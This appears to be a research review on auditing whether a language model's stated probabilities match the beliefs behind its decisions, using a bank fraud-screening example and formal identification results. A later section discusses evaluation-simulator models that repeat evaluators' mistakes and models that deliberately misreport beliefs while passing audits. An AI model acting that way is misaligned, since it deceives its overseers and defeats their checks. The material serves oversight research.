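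*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* checks a language model's stated probabilities by giving the model the same evidence in two separate contexts. The researchers ask for a probability in one and an action in the other, so that neither answer can influence the other. Experimenters can't do this with people, because stating a belief may change what a person does next. The researchers then run two tests on the paired answers.

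The sufficiency test checks whether the model's action still helps predict the truth once its stated probability is known. Suppose the bank's model states a 20% probability of fraud for each of a hundred payments and flags forty of them. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about fraud, fraud should be equally common among the forty payments it flags and the sixty it passes. If 35% of the flagged payments and 10% of the others turn out to be fraudulent, the model's choices used information that its stated probability left out. The auditor needs a sample of payments whose true status is now known.

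A model that stated random numbers and flagged payments at random would pass, because its flags would predict nothing. The researchers therefore add a monotonicity test, which checks whether the model's choices move with its stated probability. With two actions, the model should flag more often as that probability rises. With three or more, it should shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the state holds. Since the researchers don't know the model's utilities, they look for any set of relative values for the actions that would fit this pattern.

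Both tests follow from a loose definition of rational choice. A strict maximiser of expected utility always takes the best action, but the researchers allow a chooser to mix actions with frequencies *q* that maximise

$$\sum_a q_a\,EU_a(p)-C(q)$$

Here *EU*ₐ(*p*) is the expected utility of action *a* given the belief *p*, and *C* is a convex function that penalizes some mixtures more than others. Depending on *C*, the formula can describe someone who makes random errors, someone reluctant to depart from a default policy, or someone who guards against the worst case. The researchers prove that a model's answers pass both tests if and only if some chooser of roughly this kind could believe the stated probabilities and produce the same data.

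The utility in this definition can depend on the action and the state but not on the prompt. Otherwise, the researchers could explain any behaviour by supposing that the model values flagging exactly the payments it flags, even if it had no opinion about fraud. Suppose the bank's model flags every payment to a foreign electronics shop. It may believe that such payments are often fraudulent, or training may have made it averse to approving them. If these payments are fraudulent more often than others, no record of the model's choices could distinguish the two explanations, so the researchers attribute to belief any response to evidence that predicts the state. This convention may be wrong for a particular model. In the medical study from the last section, for example, adding a probability to the prompt seemed to change the utility a model assigned to deferring.

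The experiments used the same four clinical tasks and three actions as that study, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. To measure how much the actions added, the researchers trained one statistical model to predict the illness from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the action.

| Model | Average reduction in prediction error when the action is added | 95% interval | Tasks, out of four, in which choices clearly rose with the stated probability |
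|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 2 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 2 |

A more sensitive statistical test found that the actions carried information beyond the stated probabilities in all 16 combinations of model and task. This remained true after the stated probabilities were recalibrated to match how often the illness occurred. The effect varied a good deal by task, reducing error by an average of 16% for heart disease but only 2% for fever in children. The monotonicity results were better. Only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly violated monotonicity, and in six other combinations the data were consistent with a steady rise but could not establish one.

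The researchers interpret a failure of the sufficiency test as a sign that the model has information it leaves out of its stated probability, but random error in that probability could produce the same result. Suppose the bank's model accurately assigns a 10% probability of fraud to half its payments and 50% to the rest, and flags only the second group. If it swaps the two figures in one answer out of five, a fifth of the payments for which it states 10% belong to the second group. The model flags this fifth, and half of those payments are fraudulent, compared with a tenth of the others for which it states 10%. The flag therefore predicts fraud among payments with the same stated probability, even though the errors are random. An auditor should ask for the probability several times and average the answers before concluding that the model is withholding information.

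The paper separately checks whether the stated probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, the probability that a patient is ill, before learning the patient's age group, should equal the average of the probabilities after learning it, weighted by how probable each group is. The language models usually departed from this rule by much more than a conventional statistical model did, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. This matters to an auditor who wants to divide the stated odds by a likelihood ratio, because the division assumes that the stated numbers obey the rules of probability.

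### Sixteen answers and one hidden belief

Smolin and Wilder deal with random error by asking many questions about each case. They used 500 patients who might have chronic kidney disease, 500 moments from games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify who among them is secretly a werewolf), and 500 comparisons from social science experiments, where the unknown is which of two groups had the higher average result. For each case, they asked each of nine language models for 16 outputs: one numerical probability, two multiple-choice ratings of likelihood, and 13 decisions, such as whether to screen a patient or accept a bet that wins 9 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise.

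They then fitted the statistical model outlined earlier, in which one hidden belief *z* lies behind all the answers to a case. For every decision *j*, they assumed that

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{P(\text{no}_j)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The slope *β*ⱼ must be positive, and a large slope means the model switches sharply at a threshold. The intercept *α*ⱼ determines the threshold. The numerical answer varies randomly with mean *z*.

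After fitting these quantities on part of the data, the researchers inferred *z* for new cases from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.5. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not noticeably improve the predictions.

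The researchers also used the equation to predict decisions in a subject area and payoff format that they had left out when fitting it. The predictions remained very accurate for the strongest models but became considerably less accurate for weaker ones. A bank with a strong model might therefore be able to learn how the model's beliefs relate to its decisions on one kind of case and apply the result to another.

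An auditor may not need all 16 questions, because for the best models the numerical probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of answers. The researchers also reran the sufficiency test with the inferred *z* in place of a single stated number. For highly capable models, the average remaining dependence between decision and truth was below 5% of the overall frequency of the state. This is consistent with random error in single answers causing some of the failures in the medical tests, though the models and tasks were different.

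The probability a model states can be informative even if it isn't on the same scale as the model's decisions. Smolin and Wilder gave equivalent instructions in three forms: a probability threshold, a statement of how many times worse one error is than the other, and a bet. They estimated the belief at which each model switched actions. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they plotted, switched close to the instructed threshold in every form. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action described another way. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief that guide their choices but aren't held as probabilities. If so, a stated 30% indicates more suspicion than a stated 20%, but an auditor shouldn't use either figure in Bayes' rule.

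A model's belief can differ between runs, so predictions generally improved, sometimes substantially, when the answers used to infer the belief and the answers to be predicted followed from the same written reasoning. If the log contains the original reasoning, the auditor should put it back into the context before asking for a probability.

### Bets that contradict the stated belief

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much less agreement between the probabilities models give and how they act. They asked seven models for the probability of each event in a set of open questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Then they told the models the current market probability and asked them to place bets that would maximise either their money or its logarithm. A model that gives 40% when the market is at 60% should bet against the event.

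No model bet on the side implied by its stated belief more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against it more often than not. Most of the models had bet correctly on artificial problems such as a fair coin toss, so they seemed able to do the arithmetic. Their bets were also not random, since they mostly picked the same sides whether the prompt asked them to maximise money or its logarithm, with a correlation of around 85% to 90% between the two sets of bets.

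The market probability is itself evidence, which complicates the result. A model that first states 40% and then reads that the market is at 60% might reasonably move to 50%. It should still bet against the event, because 50% is below the market's 60%. But the prompt stressed that the market was fair, and a model that took this to mean the market's probability was correct would have no reason to prefer either side, so its choice could depend on something irrelevant. This might explain some of the mismatches even if the original answers were sincere.

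In a second experiment, which had no market, the researchers asked a question, told the model that its answer was incorrect, and recorded whether it changed the answer. They scored each model from +1, if it always kept confident answers more often than doubtful ones, to −1, if it did the reverse. GPT-4o scored 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.44. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89, so it was more likely to change an answer the more confident it had been.

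These scores depended on how the researchers measured confidence. Pal and colleagues compared three methods: asking the model for a number, reading the probabilities it gave to the tokens for each possible answer, and asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often an answer came up. Repeated asking was the best calibrated and the most consistent with behaviour, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.12 and a consistency score of 0.61. Stated numbers were much better calibrated than token probabilities, with a gap of 0.13 against 0.43, but less consistent with behaviour, scoring 0.36 against 0.47. An auditor who picked a method because its probabilities matched real fraud rates could therefore end up with one that is less consistent with the model's decisions.

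Pal and colleagues consider two explanations. The methods may fail to capture the confidence that the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence and behave differently depending on the question. They think both are probably partly true. The second is worse for the auditor, who would have no single number to recover. Pal and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Smolin and Wilder got better results with GPT-5.6, which suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve. But their test was also easier to pass, because they fitted a separate threshold for each decision, while Pal and colleagues required each bet to be right given the stated probability and the market price.

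### Why a wrong prior can pass the tests

Even if the bank's model passes both of the tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, it may still state one set of probabilities and act on another. The derivation below isn't in the paper, but it follows from the definitions of the tests.

Let *p* be the probability the model states and *b* the one it acts on, and suppose that the odds differ by a constant positive factor *k*:

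$$\frac{b}{1-b}=k\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is the pattern that a wrong prior produces. If the model states posteriors as though its prior were 5% but acts as though it were 20%, *k* is 4.75 for every payment. With invented figures for how often it flags:

| Likelihood ratio of the document | Stated probability of fraud | Probability the model acts on | Share of payments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 6% |
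| 2 | 10% | 33% | 20% |
| 8 | 30% | 67% | 80% |
| 40 | 68% | 91% | 99% |

Each value of *p* corresponds to exactly one value of *b*, so sorting the payments by either number puts them into the same groups. The sufficiency test compares the fraud rates of flagged and passed payments within a group, and therefore has the same result for both columns. In symbols, with *A* for the action and *F* for fraud,

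$$A\perp F\mid p\quad\text{if and only if}\quad A\perp F\mid b$$

The monotonicity test depends only on the order of the groups and on how often the model takes each action in them. Since *b* rises whenever *p* does, the order is the same and so is the result. (Some estimates of the extra information in an action depend on the distances between probabilities and could change slightly in a small sample, but the hypothesis they test is the same.)

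By the paper's theorem, if one set of beliefs passes both tests, then for every positive *k* there is a near-rational chooser who holds the rescaled beliefs and produces the same data. The researchers describe a pass as closer to failing to disprove the stated belief than to proving it. The derivation shows that, even after a pass, the model's prior could be anything strictly between 0 and 1.

Knowing which payments were fraudulent doesn't establish the probability the model acts on either. If the model stated a 30% probability of fraud for a set of payments and 30% of them were fraudulent, its statements were accurate. But it could still have acted on a higher probability, just as a doctor can quote the correct risk of an operation and behave as though it were much higher.

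The same shift disappears into the intercept of Smolin and Wilder's equation. This too is a derivation from their equation and not a result they report. Multiplying the odds of every hidden belief by *k* adds log *k* to its log odds, and subtracting *β*ⱼ log *k* from the intercept cancels the change:

$$\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z}=\left(\alpha_j-\beta_j\log k\right)+\beta_j\left(\log\frac{z}{1-z}+\log k\right)$$

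The shares in the table follow this equation with a slope of 2. The intercept is 3.1 and the model switches at 17% if the equation uses the stated probabilities, but the intercept is 0 and the model switches at 50% if it uses the probabilities the model acts on. Both versions predict every share in the last column. The two versions are the first two models in the earlier table of switch points, which have different priors and different payoffs that offset them.

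The two multiple-choice ratings don't help, because their equation contains adjustable cut-offs that can absorb the shift in the same way. This includes the rating whose options are ranges of probability, since the fit does not use the numbers printed in the options. Of the 16 outputs, only the numerical probability fixes the level of *z*, because Smolin and Wilder assume that stated probabilities are correct on average. They acknowledge that this output anchors the scale. Their high predictive scores support the claim that the answers reflect a single ordering of cases, but the scores would be just as high if the odds for every belief were 4.75 times greater.

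Some of their evidence does concern the level. If GPT-5.6 Terra acted on odds 4.75 times its stated ones, then when told to act above 20% it would switch at a stated 5%. It switched close to the instructed value instead. This check works because the prompt supplies the threshold or the payoffs, so it relies on the model following them, as did the methods in the last section. The prompts also asked the model to reason before choosing, so it could have written down the same estimate it would have given if asked, and compared that with the threshold. The model may have reached a logged "flag" differently if the prompt gave no threshold. The betting test of Pal and colleagues is also sensitive to the level, because the prompt supplies the payoffs. If a model states 5% but acts on 20%, and the market is at 10%, it will bet against its stated probability. But the researchers have to assume that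 the model is trying to win the money.

An auditor could fix the level without known payoffs by assuming that the model's random choices have the strict logit form that economists often use. If *m* is the loss from a missed fraud, *f* the loss from a false alarm and *λ* a measure of how consistently the model picks the better action, that form is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{flag})}{P(\text{pass})}=\lambda\left[b\,m-(1-b)\,f\right]$$

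The right-hand side is a straight line in *b* but a curve in *p* unless *k* is 1, so in principle only one value of *k* fits. Suppose that *λm* and *λf* are both 6. The log odds of flagging at the four beliefs in the third column of the table are then −3.6, −2, 2 and 4.9, a steady rise of 0.12 per percentage point. Against the stated probabilities, they rise by 0.35 per point between the first two rows and by 0.08 between the last two. An auditor who trusted this form would conclude that the stated probabilities are not the ones behind the choices, and could calculate that *k* is 4.75.

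As with the error rates, the answer depends on the assumed form. Smolin and Wilder's equation is a straight line in the *log odds* of the belief for every *k*, so if an auditor fitted the economists' form to choices that followed that equation, the resulting *k* would reflect only the wrong choice of form. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* avoids this risk by allowing any convex *C*. But with two actions, *C* can then give the curve any rising shape, so the auditor can't infer the level from the shape.

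### Whether training can guarantee honest answers

Because checking a model's answers has these limits, a developer might instead try to train the model to report its beliefs honestly. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published in 2021 by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety, describes why this is difficult. Its example is a system that predicts what security cameras will show. Someone could tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine during a disaster. The system may represent the fact that the cameras are compromised, but a person who judges its answers by looking at the footage can't reward it for reporting this.

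Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report and calls a player offside is honest but not truthful. Developers usually can't observe an agent's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly. They can reward truthful answers instead, and the paper shows that this is often enough during training, because a sufficiently capable agent with enough information gives honest answers exactly when it gives truthful ones.

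A second kind of agent answers with whatever the evaluator would believe. Friedl and colleagues call it an *evaluation simulator*. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make one in other circumstances. In every training case, the evaluator's opinion and the capable agent's own opinion both match the truth, so the honest agent and the simulator give identical answers and earn identical rewards. A training method that has no preference among agents that perform equally well may therefore produce either one. Their answers differ only in cases outside the training data where the evaluator is wrong. In those cases, the honest agent reports what it believes, while the simulator repeats the evaluator's mistake.

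Suppose the bank's developers trained its model on questions about past payments, and investigators who were always right marked the answers. Then a new kind of fraud appears that the model can detect but an investigator would miss. An honest model would report the fraud, but a simulator would report that the payment was fine, because an investigator would have thought so. Nothing in the training record would have distinguished the two.

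Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn to predict them, every fully capable agent is a simulator, because repeating the mistakes earns more reward than reporting the truth. This second theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent makes one decision that affects only its reward, and in which no single policy is best under all conditions.

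Both theorems assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. Relaxing these assumptions would probably make honest answers harder to obtain, because the agent might have no concept that matches the question. The most questionable assumption is that the training method does not favour any of the equally successful agents over the others. Real training gradually adjusts a particular pretrained model, and may well favour one solution over another. If honest reporting is simpler to learn than simulating an evaluator, ordinary training might usually produce it. The first theorem would still be true, because it shows only that training *may* produce a simulator, not how likely this is. It also applies only to feedback on behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine the model's internal activations.

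There seems to be no published reply to the theorems. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) takes a different approach to the same problem. It proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it each time how good the oversight is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The proposal relies partly on earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, which suggests that they have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. But if no evaluator in training is ideal, the feedback doesn't determine how the model should extrapolate to an ideal one. The method therefore works only if training favours the right extrapolation, and the impossibility theorem assumes that there is no preference of this kind.

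The sufficiency test could expose a simulator in some cases. If the bank's model stated a low probability of fraud for payments involving the new fraud but flagged them anyway, and they later proved fraudulent, its flags would predict fraud better than its stated probabilities. The test would find nothing if the developers had also trained the model's decisions on the investigators' judgements, because the model would then pass the payments it described as safe. It would also find nothing if nobody discovered the fraud. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could also misreport its beliefs on purpose and still pass.

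A model that was honest in Friedl and colleagues' sense would not necessarily give the auditor a probability. Their definition concerns an agent's best guess about a fact, not its confidence in that guess. A model that answers "not fraudulent" is honest by this definition whether it assigns fraud a probability of 5% or 45%. At 45%, it would still flag the payment if it considered a missed fraud twice as bad as a false alarm.

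## Using new information to recover the prior

The tests in the last section couldn't fix the level of a model's beliefs, because multiplying the odds of every belief by the same number left their results unchanged. How often the model expects a given piece of evidence to turn up does depend on the level. Suppose a fraud check raises an alarm for 80% of fraudulent payments and 20% of honest ones. Someone who thinks half of all payments are fraudulent expects an alarm half the time. Someone who thinks a fifth are fraudulent expects one only 32% of the time (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). If *a* and *b* are the alarm rates for fraudulent and honest payments, *m* is the overall rate a person expects, and *p* is her prior, then

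$$m=pa+(1-p)b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{m-b}{a-b}$$

This equation does not include utility. In it, *m* is the overall probability of the signal, the divisor that dropped out of the rescaling proof for logged signals. An auditor who knew the alarm rates and the bank model's *m* could therefore calculate the model's prior. The hard part is finding a source for *m* that reflects what the model expects.

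### Lu's two theorems

*Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) uses *stochastic choice* data, which record how often a person picks each option when she faces the same choice many times with different information. An *informational treatment* is a way of informing her, such as an interview before each hiring decision. Lu proves that choice frequencies from two treatments identify both her beliefs and her state-dependent utilities if one treatment is strictly more informative than the other. If the observer knows the signal structure (the probability of each signal in each state), one treatment is enough.

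*Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities*, a 2016 talk announcement from UC Irvine, describes a related result in which the observer knows both a person's preferences before any signal arrives and her random choices afterwards. The result assumes that she updates by Bayes' rule and that signals change her beliefs but not her tastes.

*Random Choice and Private Information* (Lu, 2015) explains how an observer can use a person's choices instead of seeing her signals, when her utility is the same in every state. The observer repeatedly offers her a choice between a bet and a fixed payoff, lowering the payoff step by step. She takes the bet more often as the payoff falls, and the size of the increase at each step gives the distribution of values she places on the bet. Those values vary only because her beliefs do.

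With two states, Bayes' rule is enough to explain why a second treatment helps. A Bayesian's posteriors must average out to her prior, whatever information she receives. Suppose 20% of payments are fraudulent, the bank's model has a prior of 20%, and the bank replaces its check with a better one that raises an alarm for 90% of fraudulent payments and 10% of honest ones. The rival model in the table multiplies the odds of every posterior by 4, but its payoffs offset the change, so it makes the same choices.

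| | Check with alarm rates of 80% and 20% | Check with alarm rates of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that raise an alarm | 32% | 26% |
| Model's posterior with an alarm | 50% | 69% |
| Model's posterior without an alarm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Model's average posterior | 20% | 20% |
| Rival's posterior with an alarm | 80% | 90% |
| Rival's posterior without an alarm | 20% | 10% |
| Rival's average posterior | 39% | 31% |

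An observer who has data only from the original check, and doesn't know its alarm rates, can't exclude the rival, which might have a prior of 39% and believe that the check raises an alarm for 65% of fraudulent payments and 11% of honest ones. The observer could exclude the rival by learning the true rates or by getting data from the better check. To fit that data, the rival would need a prior of 31%, but replacing the check can't have changed the prior. The same argument works for any factor other than 1, because multiplying the odds moves middling probabilities more than those near 0 or 1, and a better check pushes the posteriors towards the extremes.

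### Why a log falls short

These theorems are consistent with the earlier result that a log with known likelihoods leaves the prior undetermined, because the proof of that result used only what the model does after each signal. Lu's observer also uses how often the signals arrive. Tsakas explains that, in Lu's method, the observer gets the overall distribution of signals from the frequency of observed choices. That distribution is informative about the agent's beliefs only if signals arrive as often as the agent's prior implies.

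Suppose the bank's model has a prior of 5%, but 20% of payments are fraudulent. The model's prior implies that the original check will raise an alarm 23% of the time, but the actual rate is 32%. An auditor who puts 32% into the equation gets a prior of 20%, which is the bank's fraud rate rather than the model's belief. If the model treats a false alarm and a missed fraud as equally bad, it flags a payment only when the likelihood ratio is above 19. The auditor, assuming a prior of 20%, would wrongly conclude that the model weights a false alarm 4.75 times as heavily as a missed fraud. Data from a second check would support the same wrong conclusion, because 20% is the only prior that fits the alarm frequencies of both checks.

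In a real log, customers, thieves and the search tool determine which texts arrive, but an auditor who writes new prompts chooses the texts. A test set in which half the payments have an alarm would imply a prior of 50% for any model given it.

This limitation also affects the applications to people. UCLA's *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* describes a hiring manager who rejects minority applicants, either because he believes they are less qualified or because he dislikes working with them. A job test should change his beliefs but not his tastes, so its effect on hiring can help separate the two explanations. In this example, the belief explanation applies only if the applicants really are less qualified, so it doesn't cover a manager with a false stereotype. By the reasoning in the bank example, applying the method to him would lead us to infer that his beliefs are accurate and that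 he rejects applicants out of dislike.

A language model also gives different answers to identical text, whereas in Lu's 2015 theory, all randomness in choice comes from changes in belief. An auditor who reran one prompt a thousand times would mostly measure the randomness of the model's sampling. The auditor would instead need many different payments, which again raises the question of who selected them.

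Lu shows that an observer with records of both choices and true states can test whether a person's beliefs are accurate. That test would detect the gap between 5% and 20%, but it assumes that utility doesn't depend on the state. Without that assumption, a wrong prior and an unusual cost ratio lead to the same choices.

The auditor could ask the model how often it expects the check to raise an alarm. An answer of 23% implies a prior of 5%, and 26% implies 10%, so a small error in the answer can double the inferred prior. Even well-designed payments don't guarantee an honest answer from people who have stakes in the state. Tsakas points out that the signal is correlated with the state, so a bet on the signal is partly a bet on the state. A model might also report an alarm rate that fits its stated prior rather than the one it acts on.

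### Bets on a proxy

Tsakas's own method reverses the roles of the quantities in the equation, so that public information supplies *m* and bets reveal *a* and *b*. The observer introduces a second unknown fact, called a *proxy*, which is related to the state but in which the person has no stake once she knows the state. Suppose the model knows that half of all card payments at the bank involve an older type of card, and that it gives this a probability of 70% if a payment is fraudulent and 45% if it is honest. Its prior is then

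$$p=\frac{0.5-0.45}{0.7-0.45}=0.2$$

Any other prior would make the two conditional beliefs average to something other than 50%.

Bets can reveal the 70% even if a euro is worth more to the model when a payment is fraudulent. The observer uses the quadratic rule from earlier but applies it only if the payment turns out to be fraudulent. If a euro is then worth γ₁ and the model reports *r* as the probability of an older card, its expected penalty is proportional to

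$$p\,\gamma_1\left[a(1-r)^2+(1-a)r^2\right]$$

The unknown prior and the unknown value of money multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect which report minimises it. The best report is *r* = *a*. A separate bet that counts only if the payment is honest reveals *b* in the same way.

Tsakas requires a proxy to meet four conditions. First, the person must have no stake in the proxy once the state is settled. Second, her overall probability for it must match the publicly known one. Third, some event involving the proxy must leave her with the belief about the state that she would have held if nobody had mentioned the proxy. Fourth, her conditional beliefs about the proxy must be linearly independent, which for two states means that *a* and *b* differ. Tsakas proves that when the first three conditions hold, the observer can identify her belief if and only if the fourth also holds.

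The condition about what she would otherwise have believed matters when the proxy itself changes the state. In the example of the paralysed man, his wife learns that he has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug instead of a placebo. She thinks there is an 80% chance he received the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he doesn't. The equation gives a 25% probability of recovery, but this includes the drug's possible benefit. Her original belief is the probability of recovery given the placebo. She assigns 5% to his receiving the placebo and recovering, and 45% to his receiving the placebo and staying paralysed, so her original belief is 5/(5 + 45), or 10%. In the earlier insurance example, her bets made this belief look like 90%.

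She wouldn't need this last step if the proxy were a gene that affects recovery and that half of all men carry. She already knew her husband might carry it, so her original belief is the average over both possibilities.

An observer can't confirm from choices alone that the person has no stake in the proxy, that she accepts the public probability, or that the supposedly uninformative event leaves her original belief unchanged. If the observer assumes that she has no stake, her bets can show whether *a* and *b* differ. Some patterns of choice can rule out a proxy, but a good fit doesn't prove that the conditions hold. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in econometrics, where researchers replace a hard-to-defend assumption with one about a carefully chosen variable. It is hard to believe that the wife doesn't care whether her husband recovers, but easier to believe that, once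 she knows whether he has, she doesn't care which treatment he received.

For two states, the observer needs only two conditional probabilities, but they have to be accurate. If the model in the card example reported 47% instead of 45%, the inferred prior would fall from 20% to 13%, and if it reported 43%, the prior would rise to 26%. A report above 50% would fit no prior, since two numbers above 50% can't average to 50%, and the auditor would know that a condition had failed.

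### A proxy for a language model

When no natural proxy is available, Tsakas suggests making one by mixing informative predictions with noise. The experimenter collects predictions about the husband's recovery from doctors, students or AI tools, and puts a green ball in an urn for each prediction that he will recover and a red ball for each prediction that he will be paralysed. The experimenter then adds meaningless balls, half green and half red, draws one ball, and tells the wife its colour and the share of balls of that colour that represent predictions. The proxy is whether the drawn ball represents a prediction. The method works however reliable the wife thinks the predictors are, as long as she thinks their predictions contain some information.

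An auditor could adapt this by adding a fraud alert to the payment record and telling the model that the alert is equally likely to have come from a trained classifier or from a program that issues alerts at random. The auditor would then ask the model to bet on the source, first supposing that the payment is fraudulent and then supposing that it is honest. If the bets imply a 70% probability that the alert came from the classifier in the first case and 45% in the second, the model's probability of fraud after seeing the alert is 20%. Given that the alert came from the random program, its probability of fraud is 12%, which is what it would have been without the alert.

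Training may give a language model a preference about the proxy. If the proxy were the cardholder's nationality, a model trained to avoid stereotypes might avoid betting that thieves come from one group, even when the bet counts only if the payment is fraudulent. In the alert example, a model trained to trust its tools might favour the classifier as the source. If this raised the odds of both answers by a fifth, the model would report about 74% and 49.5%. The auditor would then infer a 2% probability of fraud with the alert in view, when the model's actual probability was 20%.

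The alert from the random program also has to leave the model's belief unchanged. Kawada and Kellis found that models adopt wrong answers more often when a label attributes them to a tool, so an alert might raise the model's suspicion even if the prompt stated that it was meaningless. And the model has to accept the stated 50%, although models often only partly adopt the costs given in prompts.

The model receives no money, so the bets are hypothetical, and asking directly for the two conditional probabilities may work as well. These are still elicited beliefs, but the model has less reason to get them wrong. Even if it states one prior and acts on another, its belief about how fraudulent payments differ from honest ones could be the same in both cases. Tsakas lists other difficulties with human subjects, including mistakes in updating and trouble reasoning about hypothetical cases, and an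 auditor would have to check the model for both.

### When the chooser can influence the state

With a signal or a proxy, the observer learns about a fixed belief from evidence. In Drèze's approach, the probability itself changes with the act, because the person can influence what happens. Baccelli describes such a person as maximising

$$w(f)=\sum_s p_f(s)\,u(f(s))$$

where *p*_f is the probability of each state once she has accepted act *f* and responded to its incentives.

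Take an archer who hits the target with a probability of 80% when he has bet on hitting it and 30% when he has bet on missing. A rival description multiplies his utilities by *A* if he hits and *B* if he misses. To reproduce his choices it must divide his probabilities by the same factors, and the results must add up to 1 for both bets:

$$\frac{0.8}{A}+\frac{0.2}{B}=1,\qquad \frac{0.3}{A}+\frac{0.7}{B}=1$$

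Only *A* = *B* = 1 satisfies both equations. As with the earlier chooser who held a set of probabilities, the second equation rules out every other solution to the first.

Baccelli's proof for that chooser also covers influence, provided that influence generates as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. It can fall short of this. Suppose that there are three states, and that three acts lead to the probabilities (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) and (1/12, 2/3, 1/4). The middle set is the average of the other two, so it adds no new equation. A rival with probabilities of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) makes the same choices if payoffs have half their usual utility in the first state, their usual utility in the second, and one and a half times their usual utility in the third.

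The proof assumes that exerting influence has no downside for the person, or an equal downside in whichever direction she exerts it. An archer who finds it humiliating to miss on purpose would violate this assumption.

Baccelli rejects Drèze's view that such influence is necessary, because the formula also describes people who have no influence but pick a different probability from their set for each act. Drèze's own model predicts the same choices as a model of an optimist who judges every act by the most favourable probability in the set, so those choices don't show that the person has any influence. Baccelli (2019) also argues in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* that a bettor's influence on events need not be observably incompatible with Savage's framework.

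The model that checked the disputed payment had no influence on whether it was fraudulent, so Drèze's approach can't recover its belief. A model that can freeze cards or telephone customers may influence whether future payments are fraudulent. An auditor could put such a model in a simulation and vary which outcome earns a reward, but the proof requires the model to be indifferent between reducing fraud and allowing it, and a model trained to prevent fraud is unlikely to be. The auditor would also recover beliefs about what the model's interventions achieve, which isn't what the customer is complaining about.

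### Letting the model's guesses produce the evidence

Another method uses the model's own guesses to control how often each signal arrives. It is based on *iterated learning*, which comes from research on how languages change across generations. Each learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis and produces new data for the next learner. If all the learners are Bayesians with the same prior and likelihoods, and each samples its hypothesis from its posterior, hypotheses eventually appear in proportion to their prior probabilities, whatever data the chain began with.

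Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied this to GPT-4. In one task, they gave the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If the model answered 80, they picked a random age between 1 and 80 and asked again about a man of that age. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task and took the final answers as samples from the model's prior.

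The bank's auditor could do the same with the original fraud check. The model reads whether the check raised an alarm and guesses whether the payment is fraudulent. If it guesses "fraudulent", the next payment comes with an alarm 80% of the time, and if it guesses "honest", 20% of the time. Suppose the model's prior is 30%. Its posterior is 0.24/0.38, or 63%, after an alarm and 0.06/0.62, or 10%, without one. A guess of "fraudulent" is therefore followed by the same guess with a probability of

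$$0.8\times0.632+0.2\times0.097=0.525$$

and a guess of "honest" is followed by "fraudulent" with a probability of

$$0.2\times0.632+0.8\times0.097=0.204$$

If a share *x* of the chains are at "fraudulent", the share in the next round is 0.525*x* + 0.204(1 − *x*). This equals *x* only when *x* is 0.3, the prior. If all the chains start at "fraudulent", the share falls to 52%, 37%, 32% and 31% over the next four rounds.

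For a question with two answers, the chain adds little to a single step. An auditor who knows that the posterior after an alarm is 63% and that the alarm has a likelihood ratio of 4 can divide the posterior odds by 4 and get the same 30% prior. The method is more useful for quantities with many possible values, such as a lifespan, where it produces a whole distribution. Rare events require many chains. Out of 10,000, about 10 would end on "fraudulent" if the model's fraud prior were 0.1%, and about 20 if it were 0.2%.

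Zhu and Griffiths tested the method on tasks where earlier researchers had used iterated learning with people. The most common values in GPT-4's priors for six everyday quantities, including film takings and cake baking times, matched those in people's priors, though the comparison was by eye. GPT-4's answers were more accurate than people's for the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, because people tend to overestimate these.

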